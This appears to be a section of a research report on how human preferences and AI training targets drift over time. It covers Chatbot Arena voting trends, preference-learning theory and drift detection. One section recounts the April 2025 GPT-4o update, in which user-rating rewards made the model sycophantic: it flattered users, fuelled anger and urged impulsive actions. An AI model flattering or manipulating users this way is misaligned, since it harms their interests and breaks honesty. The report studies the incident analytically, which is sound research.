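Son and colleagues built the switch from helpfulness to safety into their labels, so their experiments can't show whether people's judgments shift this way on their own. The best evidence on whether they do comes from public votes on chatbot answers. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became much more likely to reject both of the answers they saw, even though the models stayed the same. Their choices between the two answers showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. The standard for an acceptable answer seems to have risen, but that is different from a change in how people weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

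### Harsher votes on the same models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards.

Companies sometimes update the model behind a product name, so votes can shift even if people's preferences don't. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. Of these models, 33 were dated versions that their developers present as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 had parameters published as a single release. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

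They then compared each pair with itself over time:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left-hand side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$ gives each pair its own baseline, so a pair of weak models that voters always disliked doesn't affect the trend. The slope $\beta$ is the average monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes for the same two models.

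The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties barely changed. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model (the one rated higher overall) about two thirds of the time. In 2024 this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error that allows a total change of at most about 2 points in either direction, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9 points, but only 8 percent of the votes come from that year.

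Across the whole site, 19.4 percent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. The models improved over that period, and an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against an average model from May 2023. A developer who looked only at the overall rejection rate would have seen little sign that either the models or the voters had changed.

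### Did the voters really change?

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple rule. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and $r$ is the lowest quality she accepts, she rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Rejections can therefore rise because voters raised their threshold, voters noticed more flaws, or the answers got worse. The first two are changes in the voters, and no one can tell from the votes which one happened. Answers could get worse even with fixed models if people asked harder questions, a company ran the same model with different settings, or the website changed. A different mix of voters could also raise the rejection rate without anyone becoming stricter.

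| Possible explanation | Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None ruled out | All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | All, adjusted for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Harder prompts | Prompts that recur often | 1.61 (standard error 0.96) |
| Different model settings | Pairs whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
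| Website changes | Votes between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| New voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| New voters | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The evidence on prompts is weaker than the similar figures suggest. The public log has no prompt text, so the adjustments rely on broad tags such as "complexity". Two prompts with the same tags can differ greatly in difficulty. Together, the measured features of the prompts and conversations explain only about 2 percent of the variation in votes on a given pair. The estimate from frequently repeated prompts comes closest to holding the questions fixed, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

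Answers from some of the fixed models also changed. Those from Llama-3-70b-instruct, whose parameters are public, grew about 6 percent longer each month, while those from Claude 3 Opus became about 3 percent shorter. Since the versions were fixed, the prompts or settings had probably changed. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked had a stable answer length. When both models in a pair were among those eight, the rise was about a third smaller than the main estimate but still far from zero.

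The comparisons within voters are the best evidence against a changing mix of voters as the explanation, but they are imperfect because the log identifies voters by a code derived from their internet address, which several people can share. Later arrivals were also stricter than earlier ones. Among first recorded votes on the same pairs, the rejection rate rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. A developer who kept the same raters for a year would therefore probably still see their standards rise, and one who replaced them would see something similar.

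Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make a voter harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues think people slowly adjust their expectations as AI in general improves. That is plausible, but the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated in this data from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

Together, the tests make it likely that voters became harder to please, although part of the 1.71-point rise may come from prompts and settings. The data cover only people who chose to compare chatbots for free and end in August 2024, so they can't show whether ordinary users changed as much or whether the rise has continued.

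### Why pairwise data can't reveal a rising standard

Preference training normally uses only the choice between two answers. Suppose raters become stricter and lower every answer's score for prompt $x$ by the same amount, $c(x,t)$. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,t) = \sigma\big([r(x,y_1) - c(x,t)] - [r(x,y_2) - c(x,t)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Lowering both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't change how often a rater prefers one to the other, because that depends only on the difference between the scores. If the lock instructions score 2 and the locksmith answer scores 1, she prefers the instructions 73 percent of the time. If she later lowers both scores by 2.5, to −0.5 and −1.5, she still prefers the instructions 73 percent of the time. If she accepts only answers that score above zero, she has gone from accepting both to rejecting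 both, but her pairwise labels look the same as before.

A reward model or a DPO policy trained on those labels therefore can't learn that the standard has risen. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help, and neither would discounting the old ones as NS-DPO does, because old and new pairs are equally uninformative about $c$.

This does no harm when the model only has to choose the best available answer. The best RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and subtracting a constant from every answer's reward multiplies all of these values by the same factor. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels that factor, so the policy stays the same.

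A uniform shift in how strictly people judge harm matters when a method compares a score with a fixed limit. Safe RLHF, for example, tries to keep a policy's average harm score, which it calls cost, at or below zero. Suppose one policy has an average cost of −0.2 and another has 0.3. If a stricter standard adds 0.4 to both, the first policy now breaks the limit too. Pairwise harmlessness labels would still rank the answers in the same order, so the developer would need new labels for whether each answer is acceptable.

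But such labels go out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer people accepted in 2023 would have been more likely to be rejected in 2024, so a dataset that pools acceptability labels from both years mixes two standards. They propose keeping unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. They tested this on 18 models by estimating each month's shift from pairs that didn't include the model in question and subtracting it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

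A developer could do the same with raters. Suppose raters reject 20 percent of an assistant's answers in January and 25 percent in June, while their rejections of an unchanged reference set rise from 15 to 23 percent. The assistant looks 5 points worse, but because rejections of the reference set rose 8 points, it is 3 points better relative to that set. The relative figure helps detect changes in the model, and the raw rejection rate shows how well the assistant meets the current standard. A developer trying to track users' expectations needs both.

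### When the cancellation fails

A rising standard can still affect pairwise data if a dataset includes "both are bad" votes as ties. Chen and colleagues count such a vote as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings. Suppose 64 percent of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two thirds of them. With the remaining votes split evenly, its score is about 61 percent, a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.43. If only 50 percent of votes pick a winner, its score falls to 58 percent and the gap to 0.34, even though it still gets two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. A reward model trained on such labels would wrongly show that the difference in quality had shrunk.

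Leaving those votes out avoids this distortion but changes the mix of prompts. Prompts that neither model handled well drop out of the training data, and more drop out as voters become stricter. The model then gets the least training on the prompts where people are most dissatisfied.

As the weight on helpfulness, $w$, falls, voters move toward the more harmless answer in every pair where the objectives conflict. Dated pairwise votes could therefore be used to detect a shift in the trade-off, but not a rise in the overall standard, which affects both answers equally and cancels out.

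The flat trend in the stronger model's share isn't evidence that $w$ stayed the same in 2024, because opposite changes in individual pairs can cancel out. Suppose the stronger model is the more permissive one in one pair and the more cautious one in another, and wins 67 percent of decisive votes in both. If voters come to care more about harmlessness, its share might fall to 61 percent in the first pair and rise to 73 percent in the second, leaving the average at 67 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share can hide such changes.

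### Changes of mind over two weeks

A rater's choices can also change because her priorities have shifted or because she is inconsistent. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues helps separate these two causes. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed the three valid sessions needed for the analysis, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and expected gain in years of life.

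When participants saw the same comparison again, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and some of that must be noise. A person with fixed priorities who departs from her usual answer 10 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$), whether the occasions are ten minutes or ten days apart. Her priorities would seem to have changed only if her answers differed more often as the time between occasions increased.

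To look for such growth, the researchers compared the models they had fitted to each participant's sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two of these models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, their stability is 0.70. Stability fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

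Splitting participants at the median on both measures gave four groups. The 147 people with consistent answers and stable models tended to rely increasingly on the feature they considered most important, which could reflect a settled view or a shortcut due to fatigue. The 153 people with inconsistent answers and unstable models kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Another 55 gave inconsistent answers but had stable models, which looks more like noise in difficult decisions than a change of mind.

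Keswani and colleagues then tested whether a preference model trained on one session became less accurate later. For each participant, they trained a separate small neural network on each of the first four sessions, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In the group that was unstable on both measures, error grew significantly with time for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. For models trained on the second session, the increase narrowly missed significance.

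But most of the error was there from the start. If the logarithm in their regression is natural, the regression implies that for models trained on the first session, error in the unstable group rose from about 27 percent at the tenth later choice to 31 percent at the 240th. In the most stable group it rose from about 15 to 17 percent. The difference between the groups was several times larger than the growth within either group. Part of that growth also follows from the grouping itself, because the researchers assigned people to the unstable group partly by how much their session models disagreed.

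These results suggest that a short series of labels contains much more inconsistency than drift, so a method that follows the latest choices too closely would mostly fit noise. Participants also couldn't reject both patients, so the study couldn't have detected a rising standard like the one seen on Chatbot Arena.

### Values across survey waves

Opinion surveys cover much longer periods. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, obedience and tolerance, to place 40 countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance, participation and quality of life. Each country had at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023.

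Nearly all the countries moved toward the secular and tolerant ends of the map. Ten moved steadily in one direction, and six, including India, Japan and South Korea, turned back sharply at some point. Four hardly moved, and the paths of the other 20 were too uncertain to classify. A tracking method that simply extended the earlier trend would have projected the six countries that turned back in the wrong direction.

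The changes can be slow compared with the differences between countries. Daryani and colleagues counted a country as having moved if its path covered at least 0.13 units per decade, while the average country was 0.40 units from the centre of the map. A country moving in a straight line at that minimum rate would take about 30 years to cover 0.40 units. Son and colleagues simulated drift by moving from American survey answers to those of another country, so they may have compressed decades of change into a short series of labels.

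A language model can't easily replace the missing historical raters. Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how each country's population would answer. With no year in the prompt, the models' answers were closest to surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the latest survey's year made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose answers shifted steadily, the models reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the typical change. If an experimenter asked a model to label answers as people would have in different years, the labels would probably drift too little.

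*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three waves of the same survey, using 75 questions common to all three, and found that the models matched the latest wave best. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the comparison included only countries that the models already represented well, and the result is an average across countries. Daryani and colleagues found the same pattern in their own averages, but for individual countries, the latest survey was the best match in only 36 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model.

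Both studies measure social values, but respondents weren't asked to judge AI answers or say what a chatbot should refuse to say. A society that becomes more tolerant might count fewer answers as harmful, so the standard of harmlessness could drift with these values, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

### Which preference data have usable dates?

A researcher measuring drift in the trade-off would want dated judgments of AI answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A limited search found one large public set of dated votes, the Chatbot Arena log, though other suitable datasets may exist. The table compares the log with the survey and two datasets that do label the objectives separately.

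| Dataset | Dates | What people judged | Separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena log | Time of every vote, April 2023 to August 2024 | Two AI answers | No, one overall vote |
| World Values Survey | Year of each survey | Questions about values | No |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Only the order of the batches | Two AI answers | Yes, but for different prompts |
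| PKU-SafeRLHF | Liu and Yan treat it as one fixed set | Two AI answers | Yes, for the same pair |

The batches of Anthropic's data are in rough chronological order, but those after the first contain almost no harmlessness comparisons, so we can't use them to tell how judgments of harm changed.

The Arena log records the models, the vote, a voter code, the length of each answer and any refusal flag. About 5 percent of the votes on fixed models have the flag. By subtraction from the published totals, voters rejected both answers in roughly 27 percent of those cases, compared with 17 percent of the rest. Without the flagged votes, the overall trend was 1.60 points a month, almost unchanged. Voters' growing strictness was therefore not mainly a reaction to refusals. But the log doesn't include the prompts, so it can't show whether a refusal was sensible or whether voters changed their minds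 about such cases.

### The weight itself

None of these studies measures how much weight people put on helpfulness relative to harmlessness, or how that weight changes. Research on refusals comes closer. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of how chatbots decline requests, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained almost none. The study did not compare these reactions with those from earlier or later years. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) does follow refusals over time, but it tracks the models' behaviour, not people's preferences.

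Existing votes might still provide a first estimate. Chen and colleagues mention that prompts and answers are available for parts of the Arena period. A researcher could score both answers in each pair with a fixed helpfulness model and a fixed harmlessness model, then find the $w$ that best explains each month's choices. However, a general-purpose website may have few pairs where the objectives conflict, and a change in what counts as harmful could distort the estimate.

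A cleaner measurement would use a fixed set of borderline prompts, each with a saved pair of answers. Every few months, the same people would judge which answer in each pair was more helpful, which was more harmless, which they preferred overall and whether each was acceptable. If their overall choices moved toward the more harmless answers while their separate judgments stayed the same, they were probably giving harmlessness more weight. If they began to call different answers harmful, their standard for harm had changed instead.

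## How does synthetic drift compare with drift in deployment?

In a synthetic test, the experimenter decides what changes and when, and the labels reflect the new target. A developer with a deployed assistant has to notice a change, decide whether the model should follow it, and get a new version through its checks before the target moves again. Synthetic tests mostly measure how well a method learns from correct labels, whereas feedback in deployment can reward the wrong behavior. This was part of the problem with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

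### An update that users liked

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Their relative weighting shapes the finished model. This is multi-objective fine-tuning in a commercial product, although OpenAI does not give the formula or the weights.

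The April update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users even when that doesn't serve them. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Answers that users rated more helpful could therefore be less harmless.

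A new signal doesn't need much weight to have this effect. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal and trails it by 3 points on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of $u$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$3u > 1-u, \quad \text{or} \quad u > 0.25$$

The honest answer leads by 0.2 points at a weight of 0.2 but trails by 0.2 points at 0.3, where training pushes the model toward flattery.

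Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

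### Did the target change?

The intended trade-off doesn't seem to have changed. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI judged the new version a mistake by a standard it held before the launch. The weights used in training changed, and the model's behaviour changed with them. In this report's terms, this was model drift, caused by a training signal that OpenAI mistook for a better measure of what users wanted.

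That makes it a very different problem from a relabelling test such as NS-DPO's simulated switch from helpfulness to safety, where the latest labels define the target and a good method follows them. A method that followed the thumbs-up ratings would have produced the sycophantic model sooner. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may enjoy a flattering answer today and a month later regret the decision it encouraged, which today's rating can't reflect.

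The distinction also explains why rolling back to an earlier model worked. The target hadn't changed, so the earlier model still suited it. If users' priorities had changed, a rollback would have restored a model built for the old ones. A rollback also discards any improvements in the update, which in this case may have included the fresher data.

OpenAI describes two other changes that look more like target drift. One is in the mix of requests, with people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The other is a stricter standard for releasing a model. Problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability can now block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

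| Change | What moved | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings added to training | The weights on the reward signals | A new system prompt, then a return to the earlier model |
| More requests for personal advice | The users and their prompts | A larger place for this use in safety work |
| Behaviour problems can block a launch | The standard for release | Sycophancy evaluations and more weight on testers' judgments |

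Retraining was not the immediate response to any of these changes. OpenAI planned to refine its training techniques later, but it could use a line of instructions and an old set of parameters within days. Developers can also leave a model's parameters unchanged and adjust who has access to it or which filters apply to which users. An evaluation that tests only retraining omits the responses a developer is likely to try first.

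OpenAI also planned to offer several default personalities, saying that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Different people would then have different trade-offs on the same day. Most synthetic tests have a single target that changes over time, so they don't cover this variation between users.

One incident can't show what deployment drift usually looks like, and the explanation comes from the company responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, so how much the signal contributed remains uncertain.

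### How the conditions differ

The table compares the usual conditions in synthetic tests with those a developer faces.

| | Synthetic drift | Drift in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Set in advance, such as step 81 of 100 | Usually unknown, and sometimes clear only in hindsight |
| Speed | One sudden switch or a steady slide | Mixed: GPT-4o's behaviour changed within days, while Chatbot Arena voters became stricter over more than a year |
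| Direction | Usually one move from one objective to another | Can reverse, and can differ between users at the same moment |
| Visibility | The experimenter knows the true weight at every step | Signals can conflict, as when users liked an update that worried some testers |
| Source of labels | A formula or reward model that applies one rule consistently | Ratings, votes, complaints and experts, who may disagree |
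| Delay | Usually none | Time to collect labels, train, check and release |
| Effect of the model's answers on later feedback | None if the answers were fixed beforehand | Users rate what the model wrote, and may change their habits or leave |

The last row can make preferences appear to drift when nobody's have changed. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users like flattering answers and 40 dislike them. If everyone votes, flattery gets 60 percent approval. After a sycophantic update, half of the people who dislike flattery stop using the assistant. Flattery then gets 60 of 80 votes, or 75 percent. A method that discounts old feedback would treat this as a shift in preferences and make the assistant even more flattering, which might drive more people away.

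A fixed set of preference pairs can't produce that loop. Methods such as MO-ODPO, which train on answers the current model writes, come a little closer, but their reward models score each answer by the same rule however the model behaves. OpenAI's account covers only one round of training on the ratings, so it shows that the feedback was biased but not that the bias grew from one update to the next.

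### Relabelled pairs and ordinary pairs

A synthetic test can also make the new preference easier to learn than it would be in ordinary data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this with social and political opinions in *Value Drifts*. They use "value drift" for a form of model drift in which training changes how often a model's answers support, oppose or stay neutral on topics such as immigration and abortion. They tested models on 550 questions across 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers.

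Ordinary preference training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, or on UltraFeedback, changed these stances little. To find out why, Bhatia and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers within each pair. They described each answer by three probabilities, for support, neutrality and opposition, and measured the distance between the two descriptions:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(p_w(s) - p_l(s)\big)^2}$$

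If the preferred answer has stance probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 and the rejected one has 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, the distance between them is about 0.07. If one answer is 90 percent likely to take one side and 10 percent likely to be neutral, and the other is 90 percent likely to take the opposite side and 10 percent likely to be neutral, the distance is about 1.27. In both datasets, most pairs had very small distances. The two answers tended to differ in length, tone or style, so the label carried little information about which stance the rater preferred.

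The researchers then made a dataset in which the label did carry that information. They took 9,453 prompts from the same two sources and had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. They labeled every supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and every opposing answer as preferred in the other. The distance between the two answers was large in most pairs.

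The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed for a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO is a common algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO is similar to DPO but uses no reference model.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | **0.53** | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | **0.46** | 0.02 |
| Climate action, support | 0.05 | **0.44** | 0.24 |
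| Climate action, oppose | 0.04 | **0.57** | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | **0.84** | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | **0.90** | 0.00 |

The sharper contrast made a very large difference with DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO had raised support by only 0.02 for immigration, 0.01 for climate action and 0.07 for abortion. A relabelling experiment that uses strongly opposed answers could therefore make DPO seem to follow a new preference quickly, even though ordinary pairs would barely change the model.

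The contrast within pairs is only part of the explanation. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback but by only 0.05 on the synthetic pairs that favoured support. SimPO raised it by 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. Bhatia and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback changes as minimal, but for these two algorithms they were sometimes larger than the changes from data designed to shift the stance. The researchers attribute PPO's small response to the synthetic pairs to its penalty for leaving the reference model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. This supports the earlier concern that the penalty can also limit a model's movement towards a new target.

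Before preference training, the models learned to imitate example answers, and this stage also largely set their stances. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral, and in a sample of the neutral ones, 62 percent were refusals or close to it. Models trained on WildChat quickly became more neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, 67 percent of the relevant examples supported the topic, and models trained on it leaned toward support. A developer whose standard changes may therefore need to revise the example answers as well as collect new preference pairs.

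Bhatia and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness or harmlessness. Two answers can take the same position on immigration but differ greatly in harmlessness, and raters chose between many of Anthropic's pairs specifically for harmlessness. The finding is still a reason to check how much the answers in a synthetic test differ. Son and colleagues avoided artificially opposed texts by relabelling Anthropic's original answers, although they favoured pairs whose labels would flip.

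### Training on each year as it comes

Retraining on the newest data every year in response to drift may still leave a model unprepared for the next year. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this approach failed completely.

In one experiment, researchers put a year from 2024 to 2027 in front of identical multiple-choice science questions. They first trained a one-billion-parameter model on a mixture of three behaviours, each of which was to answer questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled 2025, and after that to those labelled 2026. Each round improved accuracy on the year used for training, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout, even though the questions were the same.

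A short calculation shows why. Let $p_i$ be the share of the time the model uses behaviour $i$, and let $r_i$ be the average reward that behaviour earns on the training questions. The shares come from underlying scores $\eta_i$ through $p_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and training raises the average reward $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$. The push on each score is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \eta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

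Training strengthens behaviours that earn more reward than average and weakens the rest, but it never creates a new one. Under all three behaviours, the model refuses questions from 2027, so changing their shares cannot produce a correct answer for that year.

The first round is more informative. On questions from 2025, the behaviour that stops in 2025 and the one that stops in 2026 give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the data don't favour the one that will also work in 2026. According to the formula, the behaviour with the larger initial share gets more reinforcement. The 2025 cutoff started with the larger share, and after that round the model used it 81 percent of the time.

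Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure into the model, so their result shows that a model can succeed on every past period and still fail on the next, but not how often this happens in practice. Real assistants don't receive the same quiz with a new date on it, and a refusal rule based on the date is much cruder than a change in what people consider harmful. The researchers suggest keeping clues about the date out of training prompts where possible. That might conflict with tracking if a model also uses the date to identify which standard currently applies.

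Two models that have learned to allow lock instructions and refuse advice on disabling alarms may score identically on all of this year's prompts and still handle next year's requests about smart locks very differently. A researcher testing for shifting trade-offs can detect that difference only by holding back a later period and including requests that were rare or absent before it. NS-DPO's tests hold back the final step, but its prompts come from the same pool as the training prompts.

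### Can anyone tell when real drift happened?

Many monitoring systems try to detect drift by comparing older data with newer data. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the result depends heavily on where the older data ends and the newer data begins. They study data streams, in which examples arrive one after another, but their argument applies directly to votes on an assistant's answers.

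Suppose the weight on helpfulness falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over 60 weeks. A developer who compares the first 30 weeks with the last 30 gets averages of 0.65 and 0.35, a difference of 0.30. If the weight instead stays at 0.8 for 45 weeks and then drops suddenly to 0.2, the averages are 0.80 and 0.50, and the difference is again 0.30. But the developer should discard all data from before week 45 only in the second case, because the gradual decline has no clean break.

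Splitting the data at week 45 distinguishes the sudden drop from the gradual fall. The drop now appears at its full size of 0.60, while the fall still appears as 0.30. But the developer would have to know in advance to split at week 45. Trying many possible splits helps, as some detectors do, but when votes are noisy, more splits also mean more chances of a false alarm.

The developer also can't easily check whether an alarm was right, because real data rarely include a record of when the underlying preferences changed. Better accuracy doesn't prove that a detector found real drift, though Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that researchers often treat it as proof. A detector that raises frequent alarms also causes frequent retraining, and retraining on fresh data can improve accuracy whether or not the alarms were correct.

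Another problem for assistants is that label-free detectors respond only to changes in the inputs. They might pick up an increase in requests for personal advice, but they can't pick up stricter standards for answers to the same questions. Detecting that change requires current judgments, which are usually the most expensive data to collect.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested how much drift detectors help by comparing them with simpler schedules that retrain at fixed intervals. The 11 data streams they used included electricity prices, weather and typing patterns. Some of the strongest results came from random forests, which combine many decision trees. One version retrained only on recent examples and another on all examples so far. Two forests with more elaborate designs learned from each example as it arrived, and one of these used drift detection.

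The elaborate forest with drift detection had the best typical rank of all the methods when the elaborate forests could update after every example. When all four forests had to follow the same slower update schedule, a simple forest came first on every stream. The one retrained on all past data won on eight streams, and the one retrained on recent data won on three. Old data evidently remain useful in many changing environments, which is a reason not to discount old preference labels by default.

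The experiment is weaker evidence against drift detection than it may seem. Most of the detectors used simpler classifiers than the forests, so much of the forests' lead came from the classifier. With those simpler classifiers, the best detector did better than resetting the model at fixed intervals, at least by typical rank. Every method also ran at its default settings. The results do support a requirement that any method said to respond to drift should beat plain retraining on a fixed schedule, with the same labels and number of updates. Tests of language models often lack this comparison.

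### Labels and approval take time

Synthetic tests usually let a method train on each new label and use the updated model immediately. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied delays in both steps with BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank that uses machine learning to accept or refuse transactions. Correct labels typically arrive there after 10 days, and a retrained model needs another 28 days to pass the bank's checks and enter service.

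The study used about 1.1 million transactions spanning 5.6 years. For security reasons, the researchers built their own classifier on the bank's instructions instead of using the one in service. They compared 16 ways of deciding when to retrain, first without delays and then with them.

Without delays, the best method scored 0.5909 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With delays, a different method scored best, at 0.5871. The researchers estimate that this gap of 0.0038 corresponds to roughly 1,100 transactions. The gap is also large relative to the benefit of retraining, which Simonetto and colleagues report was overstated by up to 39.86 percent when delays were ignored. That figure is consistent with a score of about 0.5775 without retraining, in which case delays reduce the gain from about 0.0134 to 0.0096.

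Delays changed the ranking of methods as well as their scores. Some settings that gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of retrainings no longer did so once delays were included. Halving or doubling the deployment time changed the ranking again. A developer who relies on a leaderboard from a test without delays could therefore choose the wrong method.

When the researchers applied the bank's delays to a smaller dataset of electricity prices, no retraining schedule did better than leaving the original model unchanged. With a total delay of 10 days, retraining was worthwhile if it happened often enough.

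As in the earlier example with policies A, B and C, slow adaptation can do worse than the fixed compromise B. If the weight on helpfulness switches between 0.8 and 0.2 and each new model enters service 38 days after a switch, the retrained assistant falls 0.30 short of the best score for those 38 days, while B always falls 0.10 short. Retraining therefore beats B only if each target lasts more than 114 days, even if the developer notices every change at once and the method learns the new target perfectly. NS-DPO and other methods that need fewer new labels can shorten the wait for data but not the checks. A prompt edit like OpenAI's avoids most of the wait if the model responds to the instruction and the developer is willing to test it less thoroughly.

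The bank's results also complicate the case against drift detectors. One detector did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. For a bank that has to validate every new model by hand, needing fewer retrainings matters much more than a small difference in accuracy. When only seven or fewer retrainings were allowed, a fixed schedule was best. Training on the latest 400,000 transactions also beat training on all of them, whereas Gower-Winter and colleagues found that keeping all the data usually helped. The right amount of history seems to depend on the data, so a developer has to measure it.

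A transaction classifier is much simpler than a chatbot, and each transaction eventually gets an outcome that the bank can use as a label, but there may never be a definite answer to whether an assistant should have explained how to open a lock. The bank's delays are therefore a useful example of how to run the test, but the numbers don't apply to chatbots. An evaluator of language models would need to record how long a developer takes to collect judgments, train a candidate model and approve it.

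### What an artificial change makes possible

Real data still isn't a good substitute for synthetic drift. Calculating dynamic regret requires the true weight at every step, and a deployment log doesn't contain it. If an assistant's ratings fall after an update, the cause could be a change in the model, the users, the prompts or the rating button. In a simulation, a researcher can change one of these and keep the others fixed.

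*Toward Drift-Aware Database Benchmarking* (Liu and Borovica-Gajic, 2026) argues for controlled drift in database testing. Researchers often imitate drift by switching from one fixed dataset to another or by adjusting queries by hand. Liu and Borovica-Gajic object that such tests are hard to repeat and compare because each team invents its own change. They propose a short specification file that states the kind of drift, the data it applies to, its size and how it unfolds over time. The file can also record a random seed so that another team can generate exactly the same changes.

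A specification for a shifting trade-off could look like this:

- **What changes:** the weight on helpfulness, with the harmlessness standard and the mix of prompts held fixed.
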